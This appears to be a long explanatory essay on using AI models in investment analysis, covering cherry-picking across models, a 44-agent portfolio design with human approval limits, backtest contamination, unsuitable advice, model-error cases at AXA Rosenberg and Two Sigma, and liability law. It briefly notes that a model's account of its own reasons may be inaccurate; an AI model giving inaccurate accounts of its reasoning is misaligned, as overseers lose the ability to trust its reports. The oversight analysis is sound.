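A "buy" is much weaker evidence when an analyst asks several models and reports any favourable answer. Suppose half the stocks an analyst considers are good, and each model independently answers "buy" for 70% of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones. If the analyst picks one model in advance and it answers "buy", the stock is good with probability 70%. If the analyst asks five models and recommends the stock when any of them answers "buy", 99.8% of good stocks are recommended, but so are 83% of poor ones. The probability that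 a recommended stock is good falls to 55%, although the committee sees the same memo in both cases.

Correlated errors reduce the 83%, because models that make the same mistakes give the analyst fewer chances of a different answer. But the analyst can also look for a different answer by rewording the request or running it again. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4.1's choices were not far from random when the evidence was balanced, so one model may be enough to produce a different answer.

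An honest analyst who checks only the unwelcome answers for mistakes will get much the same result as a dishonest one, even if every correction is justified.

### A portfolio built by 44 agents

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a design in which AI agents carry out strategic asset allocation, which means deciding how much of a fund to hold in broad classes such as US shares or government bonds. This delegates far more than writing memos. All three researchers are co-founders of Altbridge, the firm behind the design, so they have an interest in its success.

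| Agents | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Macro agent | 1 | Classifies the economy as in expansion, late-cycle, recession or recovery |
| Asset-class agents | 18 | Each estimates the return and volatility of one asset class |
| Covariance agent | 1 | Estimates how the asset classes move together |
| Portfolio agents | 21 | Each builds a portfolio by a different method, reviews two others and votes |
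| Risk officer agent | 1 | Writes a risk report on each portfolio |
| Chief investment officer (CIO) agent | 1 | Combines the portfolios and writes a memo for the board |
| Meta agent | 1 | Compares past forecasts with results and rewrites the agents' code and instructions |

People write the investment policy statement, which sets the fund's aims and limits, and a committee approves or rejects the final recommendation. The meta agent can make smaller changes alone, but people must approve larger ones, and it can't edit the policy statement.

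Some limits are ones the agents cannot break. In a trial run in March 2026, they could use only 18 asset classes, and the tracking error (the standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's return and its benchmark's) could not exceed 6%. Other limits were targets that the agents could miss if they reported the miss. The final portfolio's expected volatility was 7.54%, below the target range of 8% to 12%, and the board memo would list this for discussion.

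Ang and colleagues argue that flagging deviations outside set limits keeps a human in the loop for every consequential deviation. But a lot of the judgement happens within the limits. For US growth shares, five methods gave expected returns between 3.2% and 13.3% a year. The agent chose 6.2%, two percentage points below an automatic blend of the methods. Its rules would have allowed any figure in that range, so a committee that looks only at flagged deviations would never discuss the choice. The low figure may reflect sensible caution about expensive shares. It may also reflect a general bearish leaning, which the researchers say they can't cleanly rule out, although they saw no permanent one in runs on past data.

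Ang and colleagues think correlated errors are the risk most likely to worry a human CIO. If the portfolio agents and the CIO agent all use the same language model, they may share mistakes that peer review doesn't catch. This could "convert apparent diversification across 21 methods into a single hidden bet". Ordinary code does the portfolio calculations, so the researchers see the danger in the steps where a language model weighs the results. They propose using models from several developers, for instance one model family for each type of portfolio method.

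Changing the language model behind the portfolio agents would help with mistakes that come from the model, but it wouldn't correct errors in the return and risk estimates the agents share. If the covariance agent gets a figure wrong, all the portfolio agents work from it, including the one whose job is to differ as much as possible from the others.

The CIO agent's choice in the trial run could make a shared mistake worse, because it gave more weight to portfolios close to the average of all 21, and a shared mistake shifts that average. This weighting gave the largest share, 11.1%, to a method that the agents' vote and performance scores had ranked 19th, and only 3.1% to the top-ranked method. Ang and colleagues defend this as a cautious choice when expected returns are hard to estimate, which is reasonable if the methods' errors are mostly independent.

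### When the model changes

AI companies update and retire their models, and a user may not notice. Suppose an investor asks an AI product to value the pump maker in March and gets $90, then sends the same request in June and gets $100. The company's prospects may have improved, or the product may be running a different model. To find out, the investor can resend the March documents several times, to allow for variation between runs. If the product now gives about $100 for the old documents, the model has changed.

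Using the same version of a model doesn't make every answer repeatable. Ang and colleagues cite research in which identical requests produced different outputs even with the temperature at zero and other settings fixed. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the system handles at the same time. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model writes.

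An investor who saves only the request may be unable to recover the answer behind a decision. Ang and colleagues recommend archiving the exact request, the output and the model's identifier. The archive can show what the investor relied on, but not that the model would give the same answer again.

### Backtests that contain the answer

Firms normally test a new method with a backtest, which applies it to past data and measures how it would have performed. Backtesting works poorly for a language model that may have learned in training what happened next. In the 44-agent design, the firm can backtest the portfolio formulas in the usual way, but not the agents' judgements about which formula suits market conditions.

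Removing company names and dates makes past events harder for a model to recognise, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge of them. Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a given date, but these models are much smaller than the leading ones.

Testing on events that haven't happened yet avoids the problem but takes time. The tracking error in the March 2026 run was 2.41%. If such a portfolio really beat its benchmark by one percentage point a year, its average advantage would take about (2 × 2.41 ÷ 1)² = 23 years to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Earnings forecasts are quicker to test. Ang and colleagues cite Koijen and Levy, who refined their requests during the first half of a quarter and tested them on announcements in the second half.

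Training data that covers the test period doesn't guarantee a good backtest, either. *PORTBENCH* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) had ten models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, manage portfolios in four past periods for cautious, balanced and aggressive investors. In 65 of 120 cases, the model's portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio than one that split the money equally among all the assets. In the falling market of 2022, none of the 30 portfolios did. The failures are a useful warning, but nobody can tell how much of the success came from the models' memory of those periods.

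### Errors passed from agent to agent

Splitting a decision among agents creates more places for it to go wrong. If a chain has six steps and each is independently right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). A reviewer might reasonably expect correcting an early step to improve everything after it.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing one step of a model's work with a reference answer and rerunning the later steps. They scored each step from 0 to 1, mostly on how closely it matched the reference answer for that step. Correcting the reading of the market raised the score for the next step, buy and sell signals, by 0.63. But it raised the score for the portfolio weights by only 0.02 on average, and lowered it in 40 of 110 cases. Correcting the signals also raised the score for the weights by 0.02.

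The first of these gains came partly from the experiment's design, because the reference market reading and the reference signals follow the same rule about recent returns. The reference portfolio isn't necessarily the best one, so a lower score doesn't prove that a portfolio is a worse investment. The experiment also used separate, fixed requests instead of agents that discuss their work. Still, the experiment gives a reviewer good reason to check the final portfolio after correcting an early mistake.

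In the 44-agent design, one mistake by the macro agent can affect the result at several points. Its verdict on the economy goes to all 18 asset-class agents. The verdict also affects how much the portfolio agents' votes count and how the CIO agent combines the portfolios. A person who corrects it has to rerun all of these steps.

### Advice that doesn't fit the client

Some faults don't show in any single output. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance and other details. They asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to divide each client's money among 20 investment products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the advice from the client's details and see which ones mattered.

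For GPT-4o, the client's stated risk tolerance made up 88% of the predictive weight for the share of money in equities. For the GPT-5.4 versions it was between 54% and 69%. Ross and Lo measure this dependence by squaring each detail's share of the weight and adding the squares:

feature concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

The score is 1 if a single detail determines the advice and 1/k if all k details matter equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for equities, and almost all of that came from risk tolerance (0.882² ≈ 0.78).

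Suppose two clients describe themselves as aggressive investors. One is 30 and won't need the money for decades. The other is 70, has debts and needs the money within five years. Both are willing to take risks, but only the younger one can afford large losses. A model that gives most weight to the word "aggressive" will recommend similar portfolios, and each recommendation may look sensible on its own.

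Advice that depends heavily on one client detail isn't always faulty. GPT-4o's advice on tax-advantaged accounts, which include a college savings plan, depended most on whether the client had an education goal, as it should. Ross and Lo also cite researchers who consider it broadly appropriate for advice to follow risk tolerance. Because there is no correct portfolio for comparison, the study can show that age and time horizon had little influence, but not exactly how much they should have had.

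Requiring the models to search the web made their portfolios more diversified, but for the three GPT-5.4 versions it also made different clients' portfolios more alike. When search was only available or encouraged, the model used it for under 1% of clients. A firm whose AI adviser has web access should therefore check the logs to see whether it searches.

### Confidential information and loss of skill

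An investor can also give away information by asking for advice. The company that runs the model normally receives the request and may store it, and parts of it may end up in web searches. An analyst who writes "We plan to sell our 4% stake in the pump maker next week. What is it worth?" has disclosed a trade that could move the price. Comparing four providers' models discloses the trade to four companies. The valuation doesn't depend on the planned sale, so the analyst can leave the plan out of the request.

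Loss of skill takes longer to notice. People learn where valuations go wrong by building them and finding their own mistakes. An analyst who has only approved AI valuations gets little of that practice, so a firm's review can weaken while its written procedure stays the same. Ang and colleagues describe a related danger from aviation and industrial automation, where people monitoring an automated system can lose track of what it is doing. They warn that a committee could similarly rubber-stamp the board memo, and suggest requiring the committee to record a response to every flagged deviation.

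### AXA Rosenberg's hidden error

Two US cases show what can happen inside a firm when its model turns out to be faulty. Both involved quantitative models, which apply mathematical rules in computer code, rather than language models.

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a model that made investment decisions largely without human involvement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes an error in that model. One component measured risk, and another, called the Optimizer, used those measurements to choose a portfolio. In 2007, two programmers connected a new version of the risk component to the Optimizer. Some risk figures arrived as percentages and others as decimals, and the code did not convert them to the same scale. The Optimizer therefore treated a 5% risk written as 0.05 as a hundred times smaller than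 one written as 5, and gave far too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as trouble in one industry.

Nobody independent checked the programmers' code, and the firm's simulations did not detect the error. But clients noticed its effects and complained about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2007 | The firm starts using the faulty code |
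| June 2009 | An employee finds the error and urges an immediate fix; a senior official tells staff to keep quiet and wait |
| September 2009 | The investment committee approves the fix, though some members don't know there was an error |
| October 2009 | The official tells the board he is "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model |
| November 2009 | An employee tells the chief executive |
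| April 2010 | The firm tells its clients |

The official was Barr Rosenberg, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). He had co-founded the firm and written the original model, and he was chairman and owned or controlled 21% of the company. Only he and a small group of trusted employees had full access to the code.

The error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. That figure covers the whole life of the error, so it doesn't show how much clients lost because of the delay after June 2009. The firm repaid the losses and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million, and the SEC barred him from the industry. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2012), these were the first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model.

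The committee's vote in September 2009 was a purely formal approval. Its members had the authority to change the model, but some of them didn't know what they were approving.

AXA Rosenberg also required staff to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any breakdown in risk controls that caused a loss of $25,000 or more. The rule failed because the person with the most influence over the model told staff not to report the error. It eventually came out because a separate team in London, which reported to the chief investment officer, had begun testing the model in response to clients' complaints. As the team got close to finding the error, employees who knew about it admitted that it existed.

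### Two Sigma's four-year wait

The SEC alleged that Two Sigma, a hedge fund firm that manages more than $60 billion, took four years to address vulnerabilities that its employees had noticed in its investment models (*Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The SEC also accused the firm of breaking a rule that protects whistleblowers. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and voluntarily repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts, without admitting or denying the allegations.

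The SEC faulted Two Sigma for lacking reasonable policies to govern its models and for responding slowly. "Doing nothing for years is not the answer," said Sanjay Wadhwa, then acting head of enforcement. At AXA Rosenberg, a known fault persisted because one powerful person ordered silence. The allegations against Two Sigma suggest that a known fault can also persist because no procedure forces anyone to deal with it.

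The lessons about people apply to language models better than the technical lessons do. Anyone can be reluctant to report a fault in a profitable system, whatever software it runs on. But AXA Rosenberg's error was in a particular piece of code, which an employee could find and fix. A language model's poor growth forecast can't be traced to a single line of code, and its answers vary from run to run. This makes a fault harder to prove, so people can more easily put off dealing with it.

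### Matching controls to risks

| Risk | Control | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without review | Review fewer decisions, with the source documents at hand; record every override and score it against results | Mixed evidence from the Spanish regulator's trial |
| Choosing the wanted answer | Fix the question, the models, the number of runs and the way of combining them in advance; keep every output | The arithmetic above |
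| Model updates and unrepeatable answers | Log versions, requests and outputs; rerun a fixed set of test questions | Ang and colleagues propose this but don't test it |
| Contaminated backtests | Count only results from after the test began | Sound in principle, but slow |
| Shared errors and errors along a chain | Use models from several developers; rerun every later step after a correction | Correcting one step did little for later ones in Zhao and colleagues' test |
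| Advice that doesn't fit | Change one fact about the client and see whether the advice changes | A small version of Ross and Lo's method, which finds the fault but doesn't fix it |
| Confidential information | Leave out names, holdings and planned trades | Reasoning only |
| Loss of skill | Have people value some companies unaided | Reasoning only |
| Hidden faults | Name someone outside the model's team who can stop it | The AXA Rosenberg case |

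Researchers have tested few of these controls directly. The Spanish regulator's trial came closest by comparing answers with and without human review, but it didn't test whether a fixed request stops people from choosing the answer they want. Ross and Lo tested web search as a possible remedy for advice that doesn't fit. It reduced GPT-4o's reliance on risk tolerance for cash and savings from 82% to 42%, but increased GPT-5.4 Mini's reliance on it for equities from 54% to 63%.

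Logging adds little expense because the outputs are mostly text. Running 20 test questions twice on each of four models after an update takes only 160 requests. People's time is a much larger expense. Giving each of the 40 memos 15 minutes would take each committee member ten hours instead of two, or 40 extra hours per meeting for a committee of five. Reviews by AI agents can also become numerous. Ang and colleagues assigned two reviewers to each of their 21 portfolios, for 42 reviews in total. Having every agent review every other would have taken 420.

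The person who can stop the model shouldn't be its author or depend on its author for a job. AXA Rosenberg's settlement required an anonymous way for staff to report problems, which would have helped the employee who found the error. A firm also needs to decide in advance what to hold while the model is off, such as the last approved portfolio or an index fund, because otherwise stopping the model will look riskier than leaving it on.

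A private investor has to both use the model and decide when to stop it. A written rule can help, such as not trading on a new valuation before rerunning the old test questions on the model.

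## Who answers for a decision made with AI

A private investor who buys a share because a chatbot rated it as undervalued bears the loss if the price falls. At an investment firm, the money usually belongs to clients, who may want to know whose mistake caused a loss and whether anyone will compensate them.

People use "responsible" to mean three things. In the narrow sense, responsibility means having the job of doing something, such as checking an earnings figure. Accountability means having to explain a result to someone with a right to an explanation, such as a client, a board or a regulator. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can make someone pay for harm or penalise them for it. The three often fall on different people. For example, a junior analyst who never meets the client may be responsible for a check, while the chief executive may be accountable for it without having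 known about it.

### One loss, five parties

Suppose an asset manager buys 100,000 of the pump maker's shares at $85 for a client. Its analyst relied on Model D's uncorrected valuation of $117, which came from a research product that a software vendor built on another company's language model. The portfolio manager read the analyst's memo and approved the purchase. The next year's earnings include no factory sale, the price falls to $70, and the client loses $1.5 million.

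| Party | Responsible for | Accountable to | Liability for the client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Checking the inputs | Portfolio manager | Usually passes to the employer |
| Portfolio manager | Deciding to buy | Firm and client | Usually passes to the employer |
| Firm | Choosing the product and supervising its use | Client and regulator | Most likely, if someone was careless |
| Software vendor | Making the product work as described | Firm | Usually only to the firm, under their contract |
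| Model developer | Building and testing the general model | Vendor | Least likely |

The last column follows English law. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) sets out how that law deals with unintended harm from AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group with government backing, published the statement in July 2026, but it doesn't bind the courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

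An AI system is not a legal person, so a court can't hold it liable, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Contracts will probably settle most questions of who pays, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains, and negligence law will cover most of the rest. A client would therefore probably claim against the investment firm, which has a contract with the client and is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work.

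The firm can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. In a small Canadian case from 2024, a passenger relied on wrong advice about fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found this argument remarkable and ordered the airline to pay damages, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025).

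The firm may try to recover the money from the vendor. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* reports the UKJT's view that a careless user or the developer of a narrow application will often be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable for uses it couldn't foresee. The vendor sells a product for valuing companies, so it could foresee this use. But it can reply that $6.50 a share was the company's reported profit, and that the analyst should have asked what that figure included. Its contract may also limit what it owes. If the limit is one year's fees of $200,000, the firm would bear at least $1.3 million of the loss.

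The client would have even more trouble suing the model's developer. English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the person who lost the money. Product liability law, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, is unlikely to help. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), it probably doesn't cover software supplied on its own.

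A loss after a mistake also doesn't prove that the mistake caused the loss. Without the factory gain, Model D's valuation is $90, still above the $85 price. If the firm would have bought 50,000 shares on the corrected figure, the mistake accounts for only $750,000 of the loss. If it would have bought all 100,000, the client may have no claim for the fall in price, however careless the analyst was.

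### Using a chatbot alone and using an adviser

A private investor who gets the $117 valuation straight from a chatbot and buys 100 shares loses $1,500 in the same fall. No firm agreed to advise this investor, and the chatbot's terms of use usually state that its answers are not financial advice. A claim against the developer would face the obstacles described above, and the legal costs would be many times the loss.

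A client of a regulated UK adviser can complain to the firm and then take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation without a court case. The adviser owes the client suitable advice even if it asked the same chatbot the same question.

The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on advice from general-purpose AI tools. The FCA has called on AI providers to add clear and consistent disclaimers, which would tell users that they lack protection but would not provide it.

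Regulators could also extend their rules to the chatbots. In the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), the first recommendation to the regulator's board is to secure and adapt the boundary between regulated and unregulated services. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), this includes reviewing general-purpose models that now fall outside that boundary.

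The boundary is uncertain in the US too. US law distinguishes personal advice from impersonal advice, which isn't presented as meeting any particular person's needs. A chatbot that knows a user's age, debts and savings seems to give something close to personal advice. Neither Congress nor the SEC has clearly said whether that makes its developer an investment adviser.

### What an adviser owes the client in the US

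A US investment adviser is a fiduciary, which means it must not put its own interests ahead of the client's. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides this fiduciary duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.

Under the duty of care, the adviser must reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest. For a private client, this requires asking about the client's finances, experience and goals. The adviser must also investigate the investment well enough to avoid relying on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information". Model D's earnings figure was accurate but incomplete, so an adviser who relied on it without reading the accounts would struggle to show that it had met this duty.

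The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate each conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. An AI tool that favours the adviser's own funds creates a conflict, even if the adviser did not intend it.

The adviser and the client can agree on a narrow service, such as managing only a bond portfolio, but the client can't waive the duty as a whole. Automated advisers owe the same duty as human ones. The SEC also notes that an adviser can violate one of the relevant provisions through simple negligence.

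However, the SEC is the main enforcer of this duty. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can sue to cancel an advisory contract that violates the Advisers Act and recover their fees, but can't sue for damages under the Act's fiduciary provisions. A client who wants compensation for the $1.5 million has to rely on state law or the contract.

In 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule for predictive analytics, a term broad enough to include language models. If a firm's technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise the effect of the conflict, not just disclose it. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so the general duty of loyalty still governs these conflicts.

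FINRA, which oversees US brokers, hasn't written separate rules for generative AI either. Its Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) reminds brokers that its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, whether the firm built the tool or bought it. Its 2026 oversight report suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used, and having people review the outputs. A broker doesn't break a rule simply by doing something else.

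### Europe, the UK and Singapore

In May 2024, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, published a statement on how MiFID II, the EU law that regulates investment advice, applies to AI. Firms must still act in their clients' best interests, and their boards remain responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers employees who use tools like ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge, so a firm can't avoid its duties by having no official AI system.

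The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classifies as high-risk, which it lists in an annex. In finance, the list covers assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not investment advice or company valuation. Providers must still tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. The Act's rules on human oversight, which require that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, apply only to high-risk systems, though an investment firm could follow them voluntarily.

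The UK focuses on individual responsibility. Its Senior Managers Regime puts named people in charge of a firm's main activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI*, 2026). When a model makes a mistake, the FCA can penalise the senior manager only if it shows that the firm broke a requirement and that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

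The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and bad ways firms have handled accountability for AI-assisted decisions. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, it creates no new rules. The FCA expects senior managers to understand the AI risks in their areas and seek expertise where they need it, and it warns against treating human oversight as box-ticking. It found firms that had introduced AI tools before deciding who would handle problems, so when risks emerged nobody had a clear way to challenge a decision. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the guidance covers tools from outside suppliers and tools that staff use to support their own decisions.

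It is less clear what "reasonable steps" will mean once AI agents act without human approval. According to Skadden, the Mills Review concluded that the regime works well while AI operates in what the review calls the Operator, Collaborator and Consultant modes. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) asks what happens when there is no longer a human in the loop. One plausible answer is that the manager would take reasonable steps earlier, for example by setting trading limits and testing the agent before it starts. The FCA hasn't set such a standard, although its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November with expectations for firms and technology providers that develop agentic AI products.

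In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The guidelines would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk. Firms would have to keep an inventory of their AI uses and apply stronger controls to the more important ones, so a model that drafts meeting notes would need less testing than one that values shares. The authority's guidelines generally don't carry penalties of their own, but it can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk.

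### A reasonable basis when the models disagreed

CFA Institute's Standard V(A) is the professional standard closest to the investor's problem. It requires members to be diligent, independent and thorough, and to have a reasonable and adequate basis, supported by appropriate research, for every recommendation. Members who use a quantitative model must understand its assumptions and limitations, though they don't have to be experts in its technical details. They must also make reasonable efforts to find out whether other people's research is sound.

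None of these texts mentions an analyst who gets different answers from four models. The table separates what the texts require from what they probably imply for that case.

| Question | Existing requirement | Inference for disagreeing models |
|---|---|---|
| Must the analyst answer a dissenting output? | A reasonable investigation (SEC); an adequate basis (CFA Institute) | Yes, if it contains a checkable fact that could change the advice |
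| Must the firm keep it? | Records of communications about advice (SEC); records that support the analysis (CFA Institute); records of how AI is used in investment services (ESMA) | Probably, at least when the output influenced the decision |
| Must the firm disclose it to the client? | Conflicts of interest (SEC); significant limitations and risks (CFA Institute) | Not usually, unless leaving it out would mislead |

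In the pump maker example, Model B's output mentioned the gain on the factory site and Model D's didn't. An analyst who had both outputs and still used $6.50 looks worse than one who never asked Model B, because the first analyst had the warning on file and could have checked it in a few minutes.

No document can settle the disagreement with Model C, which used a multiple of 14 because it assumed that orders would not keep growing. An adviser can have a reasonable basis for a recommendation that other competent people would reject, so it should be enough to record why the analyst expected growth to continue. CFA Institute's guidance on group research lets members who disagree with a team's conclusion leave their names on the report if they believe the conclusion has a reasonable and adequate basis. That guidance covers colleagues, not models, but it shows that the standard doesn't require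 unanimity.

The duty to keep records is less clear. The SEC's record-keeping rule covers written communications that an adviser receives or sends about its recommendations. The rule predates chatbots, and it is unclear from its text whether a model's answer is a communication the adviser "received" or more like a calculation on scrap paper. A firm can avoid the question by keeping every output, which is cheap, as the costs of logging showed. A firm that kept Model D's "buy" and deleted Model C's "sell" would have difficulty explaining why.

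Saving everything gives lawyers more to find, but a firm that consults one model instead of four to keep conflicting conclusions out of its files wouldn't necessarily be safer. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the UKJT found that professionals can be liable for using AI carelessly, or for not using it where a competent colleague would have. If comparing several models becomes normal practice among analysts, a firm that avoids the comparison could be open to the same criticism. There is little sign that this has happened yet.

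Clients don't normally need to see every AI output, just as they don't see every spreadsheet. But if a firm advertises that its AI models "agree" on a purchase while hiding a "sell" output from one of them, its claim is false. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 in penalties to settle SEC charges that they had overstated their use of AI.

### Tyndaris v MMWWVWM

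The best-known lawsuit over an AI-run investment also concerned what a firm had told its client. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) sets out the facts from the parties' court documents. In 2017 Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed to manage an account for VWM, a company that wanted trading without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. An AI system, K1, would analyze news and social media in real time, predict market sentiment and generate trading signals. K1 would also set the stop losses, which close a position once it has lost a certain amount.

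Trading began in December 2017, and the account's positions peaked at a notional value of $2.5 billion. On 14 February 2018 it lost about $20 million in a day. Total losses came to about $22 million, and VWM demanded that Tyndaris stop trading.

Tyndaris sued first, for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, saying that it had invested because Tyndaris misrepresented what K1 could do. The dispute raised several questions:

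- how K1 worked, and what Tyndaris had told VWM about it
- whether Tyndaris had the expertise to run it as advertised
- how Tyndaris had tested it
- whether Tyndaris acted as a prudent professional manager
- how much human intervention was appropriate

Tyndaris's lawyers denied exaggerating K1's abilities and said the firm had never guaranteed a profit, according to Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*. Daniel Mattes, whose company 42.cx developed K1, told Financial Advisor that the system wasn't designed to set stop losses. He said it produced signals for opening a position and for changing or closing it. If he was right, the client believed that the AI controlled its losses when a person or some other software had to do it.

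The parties settled in May 2020, before the court decided who was right, and Collyer Bristow notes that no UK judgment on these issues followed. The case is therefore not a precedent on AI liability, though lawyers cite it with a 2020 High Court reference number, which can make it look like one.

The settlement left open the last question on the list, whether Tyndaris should have stopped the system. VWM had asked for trading without people, so Tyndaris could argue that intervening would have broken their agreement. VWM could reply that a professional manager should still stop a failing system. A contract can prevent this dispute by stating who may stop the system and at what loss.

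Simmons & Simmons also considers a defence that neither side needed: that an AI system's independent decision breaks the causal link between the firm and the loss. They think a court is unlikely to accept it in the near future. But they point to a Singapore case, *B2C2 v Quoine*, in which trading software had made deals on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judge looked at what the programmer was thinking when he wrote the code, which made sense because the software largely followed fixed rules. When a language model values a pump maker at $117, it isn't following a rule that a programmer wrote for that valuation, so a court would have to look elsewhere, most likely at what the model's users knew.

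### The argument for a responsibility gap

Philosophers had asked whether anyone can be to blame for such a system long before Tyndaris went to court. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that learns develops rules that nobody wrote, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control it.
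3. The machine can't bear the responsibility itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Matthias used "responsible" to cover both moral blame and legal liability, a broader sense than having a task to do. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

The second premise fits language models fairly well, because nobody can predict which multiple a model will use. Unlike some of Matthias's examples, though, a language model doesn't usually keep learning from each trade, since its developer stops training it before release.

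The first premise is easier to reject. Courts make employers pay for an employee's negligence even though employers can't predict everything an employee will do. The asset manager couldn't predict that Model D would include the factory gain, but it chose to use the model, decided how many shares to buy and could have required someone to open the accounts. Deborah Johnson similarly argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that the technology doesn't make a gap inevitable, because whether one appears depends on the arrangements people make.

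A defender of Matthias can answer that this only shows who should pay. Suppose the firm had checked every input, run each model twice and kept the position small, and the share fell because all four models were wrong about demand for pumps. The firm may have to explain itself, and a contract might make it compensate the client, but it seems hard to say that anyone deserves blame. The same is true when a careful human analyst makes that mistake, though, and few people would call that a responsibility gap. The practical difference is that the client can question the analyst about the decision, whereas a model's account of its own reasons may not be accurate.

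### Blaming the nearest person

Requiring a person to approve everything the model proposes is an obvious way to close the gap, but that person may take the blame for failures they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the operators and pilots, although the design of the automation had contributed.

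A later case partly supports her argument but also shows its limits. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, as Financial Advisor mentions. They later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had also criticised Uber's safety practices, so the driver arguably took more than a fair share of the blame. But the driver had been streaming a television show on a phone, and an attentive driver could probably have stopped the car, so someone overseeing an automated system can still be at fault.

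Whether it is fair to blame an overseer depends on what they could have done. In the pump maker case, the portfolio manager who signed the approval can fairly be blamed for the loss if they had the accounts, an hour to read them and the authority to say no. If they had only the analyst's memo and three minutes, as the committee with 40 memos did, most of the blame belongs with whoever designed the review. At AXA Rosenberg, the SEC penalised the firm and the official who had concealed the error.

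The UK's regime partly addresses Elish's concern, because responsibility extends beyond the person who gave the last approval to the senior manager in charge of the process. But a senior manager can also become a crumple zone if the firm puts them formally in charge of an AI system without giving them the staff or technical help to control it. A manager in that position should ask in writing for what they need before the system makes its first trade, since it will be hard to show afterwards what reasonable steps were possible.
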